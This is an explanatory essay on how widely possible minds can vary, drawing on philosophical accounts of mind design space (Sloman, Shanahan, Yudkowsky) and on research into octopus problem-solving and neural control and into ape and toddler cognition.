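# How widely minds can vary: what octopuses, great apes and humans show about the range of possible minds

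## What does it mean to call human minds a small part of the possible ones?

The space of possible minds is the collection of all minds that could exist, including evolved minds, minds built by engineers and minds that will never exist. Philosophers and AI researchers treat each mind as a point in this space, with similar minds close together. A mind here means any system that takes in information, learns from it and uses it to choose actions, whether or not it is conscious. Many writers hold that every human mind that has ever existed falls within a small part of the space. They often add that minds far more capable than any person's could exist.

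Researchers cannot check either claim directly, because nobody can inspect a mind that does not exist. They can still compare the minds of octopuses, great apes, people and the machines that people have built. But both claims are vaguer than they look, and the comparison only helps once it is clear what they assert.

### From "mind or no mind?" to a space with a structure

The phrase goes back to Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence. His 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, proposed that several disciplines work together to describe the whole space of minds, instead of asking whether a given thing has a mind. What Sloman called "behaving systems" clearly include more than one sort of mind, and a yes or no answer doesn't describe any of them. He suggested using the idea of a virtual machine, which exists as a running process rather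 than as a particular piece of hardware. The same program can run on two quite different computers, and two minds might similarly share an organisation but be made of different materials.

Sloman also thought that the space has many discontinuities, where a design either has some mechanism or does not, rather than rising smoothly from the dimmest mind to the brightest. Twelve years later, in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) contrasted a gradual rise in processing speed with the jump from a reactive system to a deliberative one. In a reactive system, information from the senses spreads through the machinery and triggers a response as soon as the conditions for that response hold. A deliberative system can also lay out several possible actions, weigh them and pick one before acting. Sloman guessed that insects may be purely reactive. If he is right,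 speeding up an insect's nervous system a thousandfold would make it react faster but would not enable it to plan.

He paired the space of designs with "niche space", the space of requirements a design might have to meet. Many designs can satisfy the same requirements, as the diversity of living things shows, and judging a design against a niche usually reveals trade-offs rather than a single verdict. He gave the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as an example of a tiny region of niche space. A machine could do very well on the test and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

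In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan later took up the phrase, including in the space the animals of Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, forms that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. He also gave a reason to distrust the human example. In people, awareness of the surroundings, emotion and the capacity to suffer occur together. A different mind might have one without the others, and studying only people would not reveal which of these features depend on each other and which merely occur together. Shanahan was speculating about machines, but the same difficulty arises for anyone who studies a single species.

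### Humanity as a dot

The best-known version of the claim is a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a sphere of all possible minds, in which humanity is a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot contains "transhuman" minds, which may be much smarter than humans but would still be recognisable to us as people. A wider region contains "posthuman" minds, which are everything a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains all other minds, including artificial ones too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits within a larger space of optimisation processes, where Yudkowsky put natural selection, which produces complex designs without being a mind.

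He argues that human minds fill only a small part of the range because people are a sexually reproducing species and so cannot differ too much from one another. A child receives a shuffled half of each parent's genes. If a complicated organ needs many genes that work together, nearly everyone has to carry those genes, or the shuffling would leave most children without a working organ. People can still differ in many small ways, and upbringing adds more, but the basic plan of the brain stays the same. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement on a website that explains technical ideas, makes the same point by listing parts that everyone has, such as a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus.

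Yudkowsky used the diagram to answer people who kept asking what artificial intelligences would be like and what they would do. He called this a trick question because it treats AIs as a natural class, like humans, when "AI" covers everything outside the human dot. He thought people go wrong by imagining themselves in the machine's place, asking what they would do, and treating the answer as a fact about minds in general. Sometimes they also conclude that a mind that acts differently could not exist. He advised against saying either that all minds do something or that none do, and supported this advice with a count of how many mind designs there could be.

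This is sound as a warning, because one mind that differs from ours in the relevant respect is enough to refute a claim about all minds. The diagram, however, which shows human minds as a small dot in a sphere of possible minds, isn't based on any measurement. Yudkowsky began with ATP synthase, an enzyme that has barely changed in two billion years and that people share with plants and bacteria, and suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. But a shared component is little evidence that the wholes are alike (a cathedral and a garden wall may both be brick), and a petunia has no mind to compare. The shared plan of the human brain is much better evidence that the dot is small, though it doesn't show how large the sphere is.

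Sloman thought there was "enormous diversity" even among humans. He named Newton and Mozart as extreme cases, and suspected that learning changes a person's mental architecture over a lifetime. This is compatible with showing human minds as a dot, since a region can contain a lot of variety and still be small compared with its surroundings. But "small" only has meaning once we say what we are comparing human minds with and which kind of difference we mean.

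### Different, or better?

Minds can differ in at least two ways, in kind and in capability. A difference in kind is a difference in how a mind is organised, what it senses or what it seeks, regardless of which mind performs better. When a dog and its owner go for a walk, the dog explores the lamp posts by smell while the owner looks at the street signs and the traffic. Their senses and interests differ, and it would be odd to ask which of them did the walk better. A difference in capability is a difference in how well minds perform the same task. One cashier may add up a column of figures in half the time another takes, and with fewer mistakes, but that doesn't suggest the quicker cashier has a different kind of mind.

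The dot diagram runs these together, because it has one kind of distance and uses it for both. Look at where the very clever minds are. Yudkowsky put some that are "much smarter than us" in the ellipse right next to the dot, since they would still be people, while the far reaches of the sphere hold minds whose distinguishing mark is oddness. Distance from the dot therefore tracks difference in kind. A reader who takes the empty expanse around humanity as room for greater ability has read something into the picture that is not there. A space could be enormously wide and still contain no mind much better than a human at the things humans care about. It could also be narrow, full of minds rather like ours, and reach far above us in speed and skill. (Yudkowsky has a separate chart for capability, a line on which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side, and it needs its own evidence.)

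Differences in organisation and differences in ability often come together. Sloman's jump from reacting to deliberating is a change in organisation that also brings new abilities. Shanahan described DQN, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned Atari video games from scratch and reached human level or better on many of them. While it was learning Space Invaders, he watched its gunship flicker about uselessly for hours, and he concluded that it did not grasp the game, as a person would, as a set of objects that move by rules. The program seems to differ from a human player in how it learned the game as well as in its higher score.

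Capability also depends on when one measures it. Sloman pointed out that many mammals can walk, find the nipple and even run with the herd soon after birth, while a human baby can do almost none of this. Anyone who ranked species by their abilities on their first day would put humans near the bottom. He therefore distinguished what a system can do now from what it could learn to do. Comparisons between animals and people easily go wrong when they ignore this distinction.

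### What animals can prove

Any mind that exists is obviously possible, so the argument can rest on real cases instead of imagined ones. If an octopus differs from a person by some amount on a stated measure, then the range of possible minds is at least that wide on that measure. The range may be far wider, since comparing animals can establish only its minimum width.

The same reasoning sets an upper limit on the human share of possible minds. Suppose that on some measure the two most dissimilar people differ by *h*, and the two most dissimilar known minds of any species differ by *D*. The whole space is at least *D* wide, so humans span at most *h*/*D* of it. If biologists describe a stranger animal that raises *D*, the limit falls. The argument depends on having a measure, and choosing one is a serious problem. It also works much better for differences in kind than for differences in capability.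 An animal whose mind is organised in an unfamiliar way is direct evidence of breadth, but an animal that fails where people succeed extends the known range only downwards, and the disputed question is how far capability extends above the human range.

Evolved minds are also a biased sample of possible minds. All of them descend from common ancestors, run on living cells and had to keep a body alive long enough to breed. This is a reason to expect that possible minds vary more widely than animal minds do, but it doesn't tell us how much more.

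Great apes are close relatives with brains much like ours, so comparing them with people comes close to varying capability while keeping the kind of mind the same. Octopuses evolved their large nervous systems separately, so the ways they differ from us add to the known breadth of minds. Their similarities to us may be a sign that a problem both lineages faced has few good solutions. For example, octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-type eyes, which they need not have inherited from a shared ancestor. If two such distant lineages had arrived at much the same mind, the case for a wide range of possible minds would be weaker.

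### How long ago the lines parted

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived roughly 6 to 7 million years ago, though the published dates spread more widely than that. Geneticists get them by counting differences in DNA. In its simplest form the calculation is

*T* = *g* × *d* / (2*μ*)

where *d* is the proportion of DNA letters that differ between the two species, *μ* is the number of mutations per letter per generation, and *g* is the length of a generation in years. The 2 is there because both lineages have been mutating since the split. Real analyses also correct for the variation that the ancestral population already carried, which makes the DNA look older than the parting of the species.

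*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dated the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, the split from the gorilla line to 10.6 to 10.9 million, and the split from the orangutans to 18.2 to 19.6 million. Such estimates depend heavily on the generation length, *g*. *Generation Length* (2026) criticises the commonly accepted genetic dates of 4 to 6 million years for the human–chimpanzee split because the generation lengths behind them have no apparent empirical basis. It prefers the work of Langergraber and colleagues, who used genetic parentage tests to find the ages of ape parents. They got an average of 24.6 years for chimpanzees and dated the split to 7 to 8 million years ago. With everything else in the formula fixed, raising the generation length from 20 to 25 years makes the split a quarter older.

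Fossil evidence supports the older estimates of the split. *Sahelanthropus*, from Chad, is about 7 million years old, and *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* (2018) follows the general view that it was among the earliest species on the human side. If that placement is right, 5.5 million years ago is too recent for the split. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* (2021) reports one estimate that goes as far back as 10.6 million years, much further than the others.

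The ancestor that people share with octopuses is much older. Its descendants split into the protostomes, which include molluscs and insects, and the deuterostomes, which include vertebrates and starfish. This split happened at or shortly after the origin of Bilateria, the animals with a left and a right side. *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals* (dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues, 2015) compared 203 proteins across dozens of species and dated that origin to between 688 and 596 million years ago. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dated it to between 581.8 and 569 million years ago. The two ranges do not overlap, although the palaeontologist Philip Donoghue co-wrote both papers.

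Most of the gap comes from the fossils used to calibrate the calculation. Protein differences give only relative ages, so researchers use dated rocks to set a youngest and an oldest plausible date for certain branching points. In 2015 the oldest plausible date for Bilateria was about 636 million years ago. By 2024 geologists had redated two Chinese deposits, Lantian and Weng'an, which preserve soft-bodied organisms very well but contain no convincing bilaterians. Carlisle and colleagues treated this absence as real and lowered the limit to about 591 million years. They acknowledge that looser limits would bring back the older dates, so the precision of their figure depends on how much one trusts the absence. A date of more than 500 million years is safe either way, because the fork must be older than any mollusc, and a snail-like mollusc appears in rocks 532 to 537 million years old.

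The split between the human and octopus lineages is roughly a hundred times as old as the split between humans and chimpanzees. Counting both branches, people and octopuses have had more than a billion years of separate evolution. Time allows divergence but doesn't guarantee it, so it also matters whether their common ancestor already had a centralised nervous system, and biologists disagree about this. *Cephalopod Brains* (2018), a review of the nervous systems of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, counts more than five separate origins of centralised nervous systems, including those of molluscs and chordates (the group that includes vertebrates). *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) infers from the same wide distribution of these systems among animals that they arose once, in the ancestor we share with worms and cephalopods.

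The dispute matters less for comparing minds than it might seem, because size and centralisation are different properties of a nervous system. An octopus has around 500 million neurons. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) puts that at about four orders of magnitude more than most other molluscs have, which leaves an ordinary mollusc with tens of thousands. The simplest explanation is that the large increase happened within the octopus's own branch, long after the two lines split. The common ancestor passed on at most a small cluster of nerve cells, and each line evolved its large nervous system independently.

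## What can octopuses do, and how?

Octopus problem-solving is hard to test. An octopus has no skeleton and slips out of restraints, and its eight arms get around apparatus that works well for beaks and paws. It often breaks light equipment by handling it, and it soon ignores an object that has yielded no food. An octopus may fail a test because of the apparatus, or pass it by using a simple trick.

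### Getting an L-shaped box through a hole

Octopuses pull hard on whatever they seize and seldom let go. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, designed a problem that this habit makes harder. They put a piece of shrimp inside an L-shaped container with legs 6 centimetres long, and set a wall with a small hole across the tank. One leg of the container sat in the hole, and the other stuck out at a right angle on the far side. The fit was so tight that the container jammed if the octopus only pulled. The octopus had to ease off and turn the corner of the container through the hole before it could get the rest through.

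Seven wild-caught common octopuses (*Octopus vulgaris*) worked through five levels. At level 0 they only had to open the container, with no hole involved.

| Level | Wall | Direction of the outer leg | Standard for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | not applicable | 80% success on three days running |
| 1 | transparent | up | 80% success on three days running |
| 2 | opaque | up | 80% success on three days running |
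| 3 | opaque | down | 80% success on one day |
| 4 | opaque | any of four, in random order | 80% success on one day |

All seven octopuses passed every level. They failed 240 of 1,469 trials (16.3%) and took 20 days on average; the rules allowed a minimum of 11. The researchers also timed how long each octopus actively handled the container. As a group, the octopuses slowed down when the wall became opaque, then recovered.

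Reversing the container at level 3 had a clearer effect. Five of the seven octopuses took significantly longer than before, though all but two still met the 80% standard on the first day. When the orientation then varied at random, six of the seven met the standard on the first day. Their success rate and working time did not differ significantly between the four orientations.

The slowdown at level 3 is the most useful result. The five octopuses that slowed down had probably learned something specific to the leg's upward position, because an octopus that fumbled at random on every trial would do equally well whichever way the leg pointed. They also quickly stopped using what they had learned when it no longer worked, which they would not have done if it were a rigid habit.

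Level 4 is harder to interpret. An animal that understood the shape of the container would succeed equally in all four orientations, but so would one that levered in one direction after another until the corner came free. Richter and colleagues think it very likely that the octopuses did the latter. They may also have picked up cues from slight tilts in the container. In earlier experiments octopuses could tell surface textures apart by touch but not the shapes or orientations of objects, which makes it less likely that they had a mental picture of the L. With only seven animals, finding no difference between orientations also isn't strong evidence that there is none. The experiment supports the claim that octopuses adjust quickly when a familiar problem changes, but it doesn't establish that they work out the solution before trying it.

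### Levers, jars and temperament

In 1959 Peter Dews, a Harvard scientist, tried to train three octopuses at the Naples Zoological Station to pull a lever for pieces of sardine. Richter and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where octopuses failed to learn the task, but according to the London Review of Books, two of the animals, Albert and Bertram, pulled the lever fairly consistently. The third, Charles, braced his arms against the tank and pulled until the lever broke. He also dragged a lamp into the water and squirted the experimenter. Dews called the experiment a partial failure, which seems fair, since two of the three octopuses did roughly what he wanted.

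The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has spent years diving among octopuses, thinks the lever-pulling task suited them badly. Rats and pigeons will work for one small piece of food after another, but he points out in *Octopuses* that octopuses take a while over each piece and tend to lose interest. He doubts the usual explanation that lever-pulling is too unnatural for them, because octopuses also learn to unscrew jars, and one did so from the inside.

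Jar tasks have generally worked better with octopuses than lever tasks. In 1990 Graziano Fiorito and colleagues gave octopuses a glass jar with food inside and a rubber plug in the top, a task that drew on their readiness to explore and handle things. The octopuses learned to open it. But the jar stayed the same throughout, so the researchers could not tell whether an octopus understood the problem or had found a tug that worked and repeated it. The changing levels of the L-shaped puzzle were an attempt to distinguish these two possibilities.

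Only about half of common octopuses get at a boxed crab on their first attempt. Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, looked for what separates the successful ones, using records of 54 octopuses that fishermen had caught in the Bay of Naples between 2002 and 2004. Each animal faced a clear box with a live crab inside and three plugs, which opened by pulling, unscrewing and sliding. Over twelve days it also went through other tests, including one for wariness of new things. The researchers timed how long the octopus took to attack a crab on its own (*t*₁) and a crab beside an unfamiliar object (*t*₂), and calculated

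*N* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / (*t*₂ + *t*₁)

An octopus that attacked in 10 seconds without the object and 30 seconds with it would score 0.5. One that ignored the object would score 0, and one that attacked faster with the object would score below 0.

Across all the tests, octopuses that were more attracted to novelty approached the puzzle box sooner and were more likely to open it, but they did not solve it any faster than the others. Season and fishing ground were also associated with differences in behaviour. The share of octopuses that open a puzzle box therefore reflects boldness and circumstances as well as problem-solving ability, and results from only three or four animals may mostly reflect which ones the fishermen happened to catch.

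Two octopuses given the L-shaped puzzle differed in which step they learned faster. One took four days to learn to open the container but 24 days to learn to work it through the hole. The other took 16 days to learn the opening step, then either three or seven days to learn to get the container through the hole (the paper gives both figures). Richter and colleagues suggest that a forceful animal might do well at tearing the container open and badly at the more delicate job of levering it, though they had too few octopuses to test this. Biologists do place octopuses on a scale from shy to bold, as Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) describe in their review, *Cephalopod Behavior*.

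### Changing the rules

Reversal learning is a common test of flexibility. An animal learns that one of two options brings a reward, and then the experimenter switches the reward to the other option. An animal that makes fewer mistakes with each switch seems to have learned something about the switching as well as the options.

Octopuses had a reputation for doing well at serial reversal learning, in which the correct option is repeatedly switched. But Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, found problems with the earlier studies. Some experimenters had given extra training on the newly correct option, some had used strong punishment, and some might have unintentionally given away the answer. The new study avoided these problems and used only food rewards. One octopus completed four reversals and improved as it went, another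 completed one, and two completed none.

A later experiment used places instead of pictures, and the octopuses did better. In *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus* (2021), some animals completed as many as 13 reversals. Some improved until they made only 20 to 30 errors before relearning the task, and the best single performance was seven errors. Cuttlefish in another laboratory got down to one or two errors, and American cockroaches, choosing between smells, learned a reversal in a single trial. The cuttlefish were escaping from somewhere unpleasant, which may have made them more attentive, and similar differences complicate other comparisons between species. Still, the cockroaches' better score is a reason not to base a high opinion of octopus intelligence on this test.

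### Do octopuses learn by watching?

Fiorito and Scotto (1992), in *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, made a more surprising claim. They trained some octopuses to choose one of two objects that differed only in colour, and let untrained octopuses watch them. The observers, tested alone, consistently chose the object they had seen the demonstrators choose. This happened whichever object the demonstrators had learned to prefer, and the observers learned faster than the demonstrators had. The effect lasted for five days without further training. (Octopuses appear to be colour-blind, so the observers presumably told the objects apart by brightness.)

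The result is odd because octopuses are mostly solitary, so it is not obvious how they would benefit from learning from each other. Other researchers disputed the result in print. In a broader review of octopus learning, Boal (1996) complained that people had both accepted results uncritically and rejected them out of hand.

Seeing another octopus attack an object might make that object more interesting to the observer, which would explain the finding without imitation. The observer would then attack the same object without understanding anything about the demonstrator or its reward. This would still be learning from another animal, but a simple kind.

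A study of cuttlefish shows why control groups matter in research on observational learning. Boal et al. (2000) tested whether cuttlefish learn to catch crabs by watching others do it. According to *Observational learning in octopuses*, a summary on the cephalopod forum TONMO, inexperienced cuttlefish that had watched others avoided being pinched, but so did those that had watched companions ignore the crabs and those that had only smelled crabs. Without the last two groups, the experiment would have seemed to show learning by imitation.

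The smell of food can't explain the octopus result so easily, because an observer could not use it to tell which of two objects to choose. Fiorito reported the effect again in 1995, with Raymond Chichery, and found that damage to the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain involved in memory, weakened the effect. This gives the original result some support, though less than a repeat by an independent laboratory would. It is reasonable to believe that watching another octopus changes what an octopus does next, but the evidence that observers copy a technique is weaker.

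### Shells, shrimps and the way home

In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues reported seeing wild octopuses collect coconut shell halves, clean the sand out of them and carry them beneath their arms. After travelling some distance, an octopus would stop, put the halves together and climb inside. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, calls this behaviour undoubtedly predictive. She thinks the octopus must imagine the cleaned and joined shells and foresee needing shelter in a place that has none.

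The observations of octopuses carrying shells don't establish foresight. Mather notes that the original report had no quantitative results and that nobody has followed it up by studying when octopuses do this. Behaviour can serve a future need without the animal having the future in mind, as when a young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter. Researchers could test whether octopuses carry shells less often when they are heading for rocky ground with plenty of crevices. If they do, foresight would be a better explanation than a general tendency to hold on to good shelters.

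In a more controlled test in 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues offered cuttlefish a choice between food they could have at once and food they liked better but had to wait for, and the cuttlefish waited. Psychologists use similar tests of self-control with children and apes. The result doesn't show that cuttlefish picture the later meal, and waiting may be easier for them than for most animals because they spend much of their time lying still in camouflage.

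Mather describes how Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues tested whether cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and how long ago. Each cuttlefish preferred either crab or shrimp, and each food was available beside its own visual marker. The less-liked food was available one hour after the previous feeding, but the favourite only after three hours. The markers moved around the tank, so returning to the same spot would not work. The cuttlefish learned to go to the right marker for the time that had passed. Psychologists call this memory "episodic-like" rather than episodic because human episodic memory also includes a sense of reliving the event, and a feeding test can't detect that.

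Octopuses also seem to keep track of where they are. In the mid-1980s, volunteers in Bermuda followed octopuses during the day as they left their dens to hunt and then returned. Many trips took an animal well out of sight of its den. On 11 occasions, something displaced an octopus from its path. One of those times, the animal found its outward route and retraced it. The other ten times, it went straight home from a direction it would not otherwise have used. Mather infers that the octopuses had some kind of mental map of the area. They may instead have steered by familiar landmarks, which octopuses can learn to do in the laboratory. Either way, following the outward trail back would not explain the ten direct returns.

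### What aquarium stories are worth

Octopuses in at least two aquariums have put out the lights by squirting water at them and shorting the electricity. At the University of Otago in New Zealand, this became so expensive that the keepers returned the octopus to the sea. Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *The Mind of an Octopus*, finds this behavior more impressive than the many well-known stories of octopuses leaving their tanks at night to eat the animals next door. He does not consider those escapes especially good evidence of intelligence, because a row of tanks is not so different from a row of tide pools.

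Godfrey-Smith himself gives a simpler explanation for even this story. Octopuses dislike bright light and squirt water at many things that annoy them, so sooner or later one of them will hit a lamp. But the accounts suggest that the animals learned very quickly how well squirting worked. An experimenter could test this by giving some octopuses a lamp that goes out when they hit it and others a lamp that stays on, then comparing how often each group squirts.

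People also tend to pass on only the striking stories about octopuses. Jean Boal, known for insisting on simple explanations of octopus behaviour, once fed a row of octopuses thawed squid, which they do not much like. When she came back, the first octopus was holding up its piece. It crossed the tank while watching her and pushed the squid down the drain. Nobody would tell a story about the many octopuses that dropped their squid while looking somewhere else. Ponte and colleagues warn that observers may misread cephalopod behaviour by treating the animals like people.

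Some stories have nevertheless held up. Keepers had long said that octopuses recognise individual people, and in 2010 Roland Anderson and colleagues at the Seattle Aquarium tested this with eight giant Pacific octopuses. One keeper regularly fed them and another touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks, all eight behaved differently towards the two people. Octopuses can tell people apart even when the people wear identical uniforms. Play was also known from stories before researchers studied it. Some octopuses, though not all, repeatedly use their water jets to blow a floating pill bottle across the tank, long after finding out that it isn't food.

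The stories are most useful for suggesting experiments. They also help explain why some laboratory tests had disappointing results. An octopus that would rather dismantle a lamp than earn another piece of sardine will score low for reasons that have little to do with its ability to learn.

### How the brain and arms share control

Octopus behaviour often looks familiar, but the way the nervous system produces it is much less familiar. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, divides the system into three parts. The central brain has 45 to 50 million neurons, the two optic lobes behind the eyes have 120 to 180 million between them, and the arms have about 350 million. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres link these parts, fewer than one for every 10,000 neurons in the arms, so the arms cannot be sending everything they sense to the brain and waiting for detailed instructions.

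When an octopus reaches for something, its brain selects the action and starts it. In the 20th century, researchers electrically stimulated the basal lobes, the highest centres for movement in the octopus brain. The animal walked, swam or changed colour, depending on the place stimulated. The researchers could not make a single chosen arm move, because the current produced the same movement in several arms at once. They also got the same movement from different places. The human brain has strips of cortex where neighbouring patches correspond to neighbouring parts of the body. The octopus brain seems to have no such map and appears to store kinds of action instead.

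The arm then controls the details of the movement. A nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm and combines commands from the brain with information from the suckers, skin and muscles. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between arm and brain and stimulated the arm with electricity or touch. It extended in almost the same way as the arm of an intact octopus, so the basic program for reaching must be in the arm's circuits. In an ordinary reach, once the arm's direction and speed are set, this program controls the rest of the movement.

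An octopus's arms run a small set of ready-made movements locally, which saves the brain from having to calculate every detail of their position. A human arm bends at a few joints, so a brain can describe its position with a handful of angles. But an octopus arm can bend, stretch, shorten or twist at any point along its length, and some biologists doubt that any nervous system could keep track of eight such arms in full.

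Each sucker has its own cluster of nerve cells and will grip what it touches without a command from the brain. Suckers on a severed arm went on grasping for up to three hours, and more strongly than those of a living octopus usually do, which suggests that the brain normally restrains them. When a researcher pricked a freshly severed arm with a needle, the skin flinched and the arm pulled away, then bent to bring its suckers towards the needle.

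An octopus's arm has no bones, but it can coordinate its muscles to form a temporary elbow when bringing food back to the mouth. Godfrey-Smith describes how a grasp near the tip sets off two waves of muscle activity, one travelling inwards from the tip and the other outwards from the base. The elbow forms where they meet. This point depends on where the food is, so the arm bends in a suitable place.

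### When the brain takes charge

These findings once led biologists to think that the arms were nearly independent. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick, Ruth Byrne and colleagues tested to what extent the brain can direct a single arm. They built a transparent maze that an octopus had to reach through with one arm to get food. At one point the arm had to leave the water, so its chemical sensors could no longer follow the food. But the octopus could see the food through the walls and could use its eyes to guide the arm to it.

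The octopuses took a long time to learn this, but nearly all of them managed it. Even in animals that had become good at the task, the arm kept crawling and feeling its way along. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the brain controlled the arm's overall route by sight, while the arm made the fine adjustments itself.

In 2020, Gutnick and colleagues extended this from sight to touch. Octopuses learned to send an arm the correct way through a maze when they had to rely on what the arm could feel. Information from the arm must therefore reach whatever part of the nervous system learns and chooses, which the researchers took to be the brain.

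The maze experiments limit what one can conclude from severed arms. A severed arm shows what an arm can do without the brain, but in a living octopus the arm is still connected to the brain. The electrical experiments are similarly limited. They found no place in the brain that moves one arm alone, yet an intact octopus can put one arm through a maze, and wild octopuses often send out a single arm to inspect a diver. The brain must therefore have some way to influence a particular arm, even if it has no map of the body.

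### One mind or several?

Some philosophers have asked whether an octopus has one mind or as many as nine, one for the brain and one for each arm. The question can be about control (how many parts of the animal take in information and choose actions) or about consciousness (how many separate points of view there are). People who agree about control may still disagree about consciousness.

Carls-Diamante argues that arms might have conscious experiences of their own. An arm senses touch, chemicals and its own movement, and combines these with commands from the brain. Because neighbouring suckers touch neighbouring parts of an object, the arm may be able to map the object and its own position. The brain apparently has no such map. One proposal is that the arm also stores this information for minutes, perhaps as long as an hour. If a system this elaborate were in a skull, many people would take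 seriously the possibility that it was conscious. But Carls-Diamante acknowledges growing evidence that octopus consciousness is unified.

The argument depends on what philosophers call the isomorphism thesis, that the structure of an animal's consciousness follows the structure of its nervous system. If it is true, a nervous system made of loosely connected parts suggests that experience is loosely connected too. But we can't determine from anatomy alone how loose a connection has to be before one point of view becomes two. Ponte and colleagues report another objection, by the philosopher Bas van Woerkum, who thinks the idea of a single unified field of experience is too simple to apply across species with very different bodies. On this view, it is better to study how an octopus combines information as it acts than to count its conscious fields.

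The severed-arm experiments are weaker evidence that an octopus has several minds than they first appear. A frog whose brain has been disconnected from its spinal cord will still wipe an irritant off its skin with a well-aimed leg, yet few people conclude that an ordinary frog has a second mind in its spine. Complex local control is common in animals. Octopuses have much more of it than vertebrates do, but the case for several minds depends on whether the arms do anything beyond such control.

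An octopus clearly takes in information, learns from it and uses it to choose actions. A single arm also takes in information and, to some extent, uses it to choose actions, but there is little evidence that it learns. Godfrey-Smith notes that loops in the arm's circuits may provide a simple short-term memory, but nobody knows what the octopus uses it for. If an arm cut off from the brain could learn which of two textures brought food, and act on this later, it would be much more reasonable to say that an octopus has several minds.

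The unity of a mind also seems to come in degrees. An octopus that learns a task using one eye can later do it with the other, but less well. In the Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010), Godfrey-Smith describes a similar effect in birds, where a skill learned with one eye transfers poorly to the other, and suggests that animal minds may be less cohesive than human ones. Human unity also depends on how the brain is connected. After surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to control epilepsy, a patient may be unable to name something shown on the left but still able to act on it with the left hand. Even an uninjured octopus has a less tightly connected nervous system than most vertebrates, so "one mind" describes it less exactly than it describes a person, though the evidence falls well short of showing that it has nine minds.

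## How far are great apes from humans?

Chimpanzees are much easier than octopuses to compare with people. Chimpanzees have hands, they see much as people do, and many will sit opposite an experimenter and point at one of two cups, so researchers can give apes and children the same tests. Interpreting the scores is harder, because people design all the tests, and even a toddler has had years of practice at dealing with people.

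Charles Darwin thought human minds differ from those of other animals in degree, not in kind. Some psychologists disagree and think human minds work in a way that no ape's mind does.

### One battery of tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia, and the children in a medium-sized German city. The tests were new to all of them, and each participant took three to five hours to complete them over several days.

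The researchers wanted to compare two hypotheses. The general intelligence hypothesis holds that people have better general abilities, such as memory and learning speed, so children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that people evolved a special aptitude for learning from and communicating with others. If so, at some age well before school, children should only match apes at dealing with objects but already surpass them at dealing with people.

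The physical tasks included tracking a reward as it changed places and using a noise to find food. The social tasks included copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, following a person's gaze, and working out what someone was trying and failing to do. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others "theory of mind".

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
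| **All physical** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high on the social ones, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts. The researchers picked two-and-a-half-year-olds because children of that age have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to a passage from the journal *Science* quoted in Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Older children would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, so the tie doesn't show that the two species have equal physical skills.

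The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a single trial of using a stick to reach a reward, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%, so the two groups tie on causality only because the stick task is included. The social gap also depends heavily on one task. Social learning involved only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

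Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better than the apes on most causality tasks, and suggested another interpretation. People may be especially good at understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. If so, the scores would reflect a more general difference than the cultural intelligence hypothesis proposes.

### Upbringing and human testers

The children had grown up in homes where adults pointed at things, named them and showed how they worked. The apes had close contact with the sanctuary staff who fed and cared for them, but staff do not raise an ape as parents raise a child. The study therefore compared animals that differed in upbringing as well as species.

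In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory settings with apes that people had raised in a much more communicative environment. The second group did better overall, especially on communication, and scored about as well as the German children had. The comparison is small because very few apes have had such an upbringing, but it suggests that much of the social gap at this age reflects the apes' experience.

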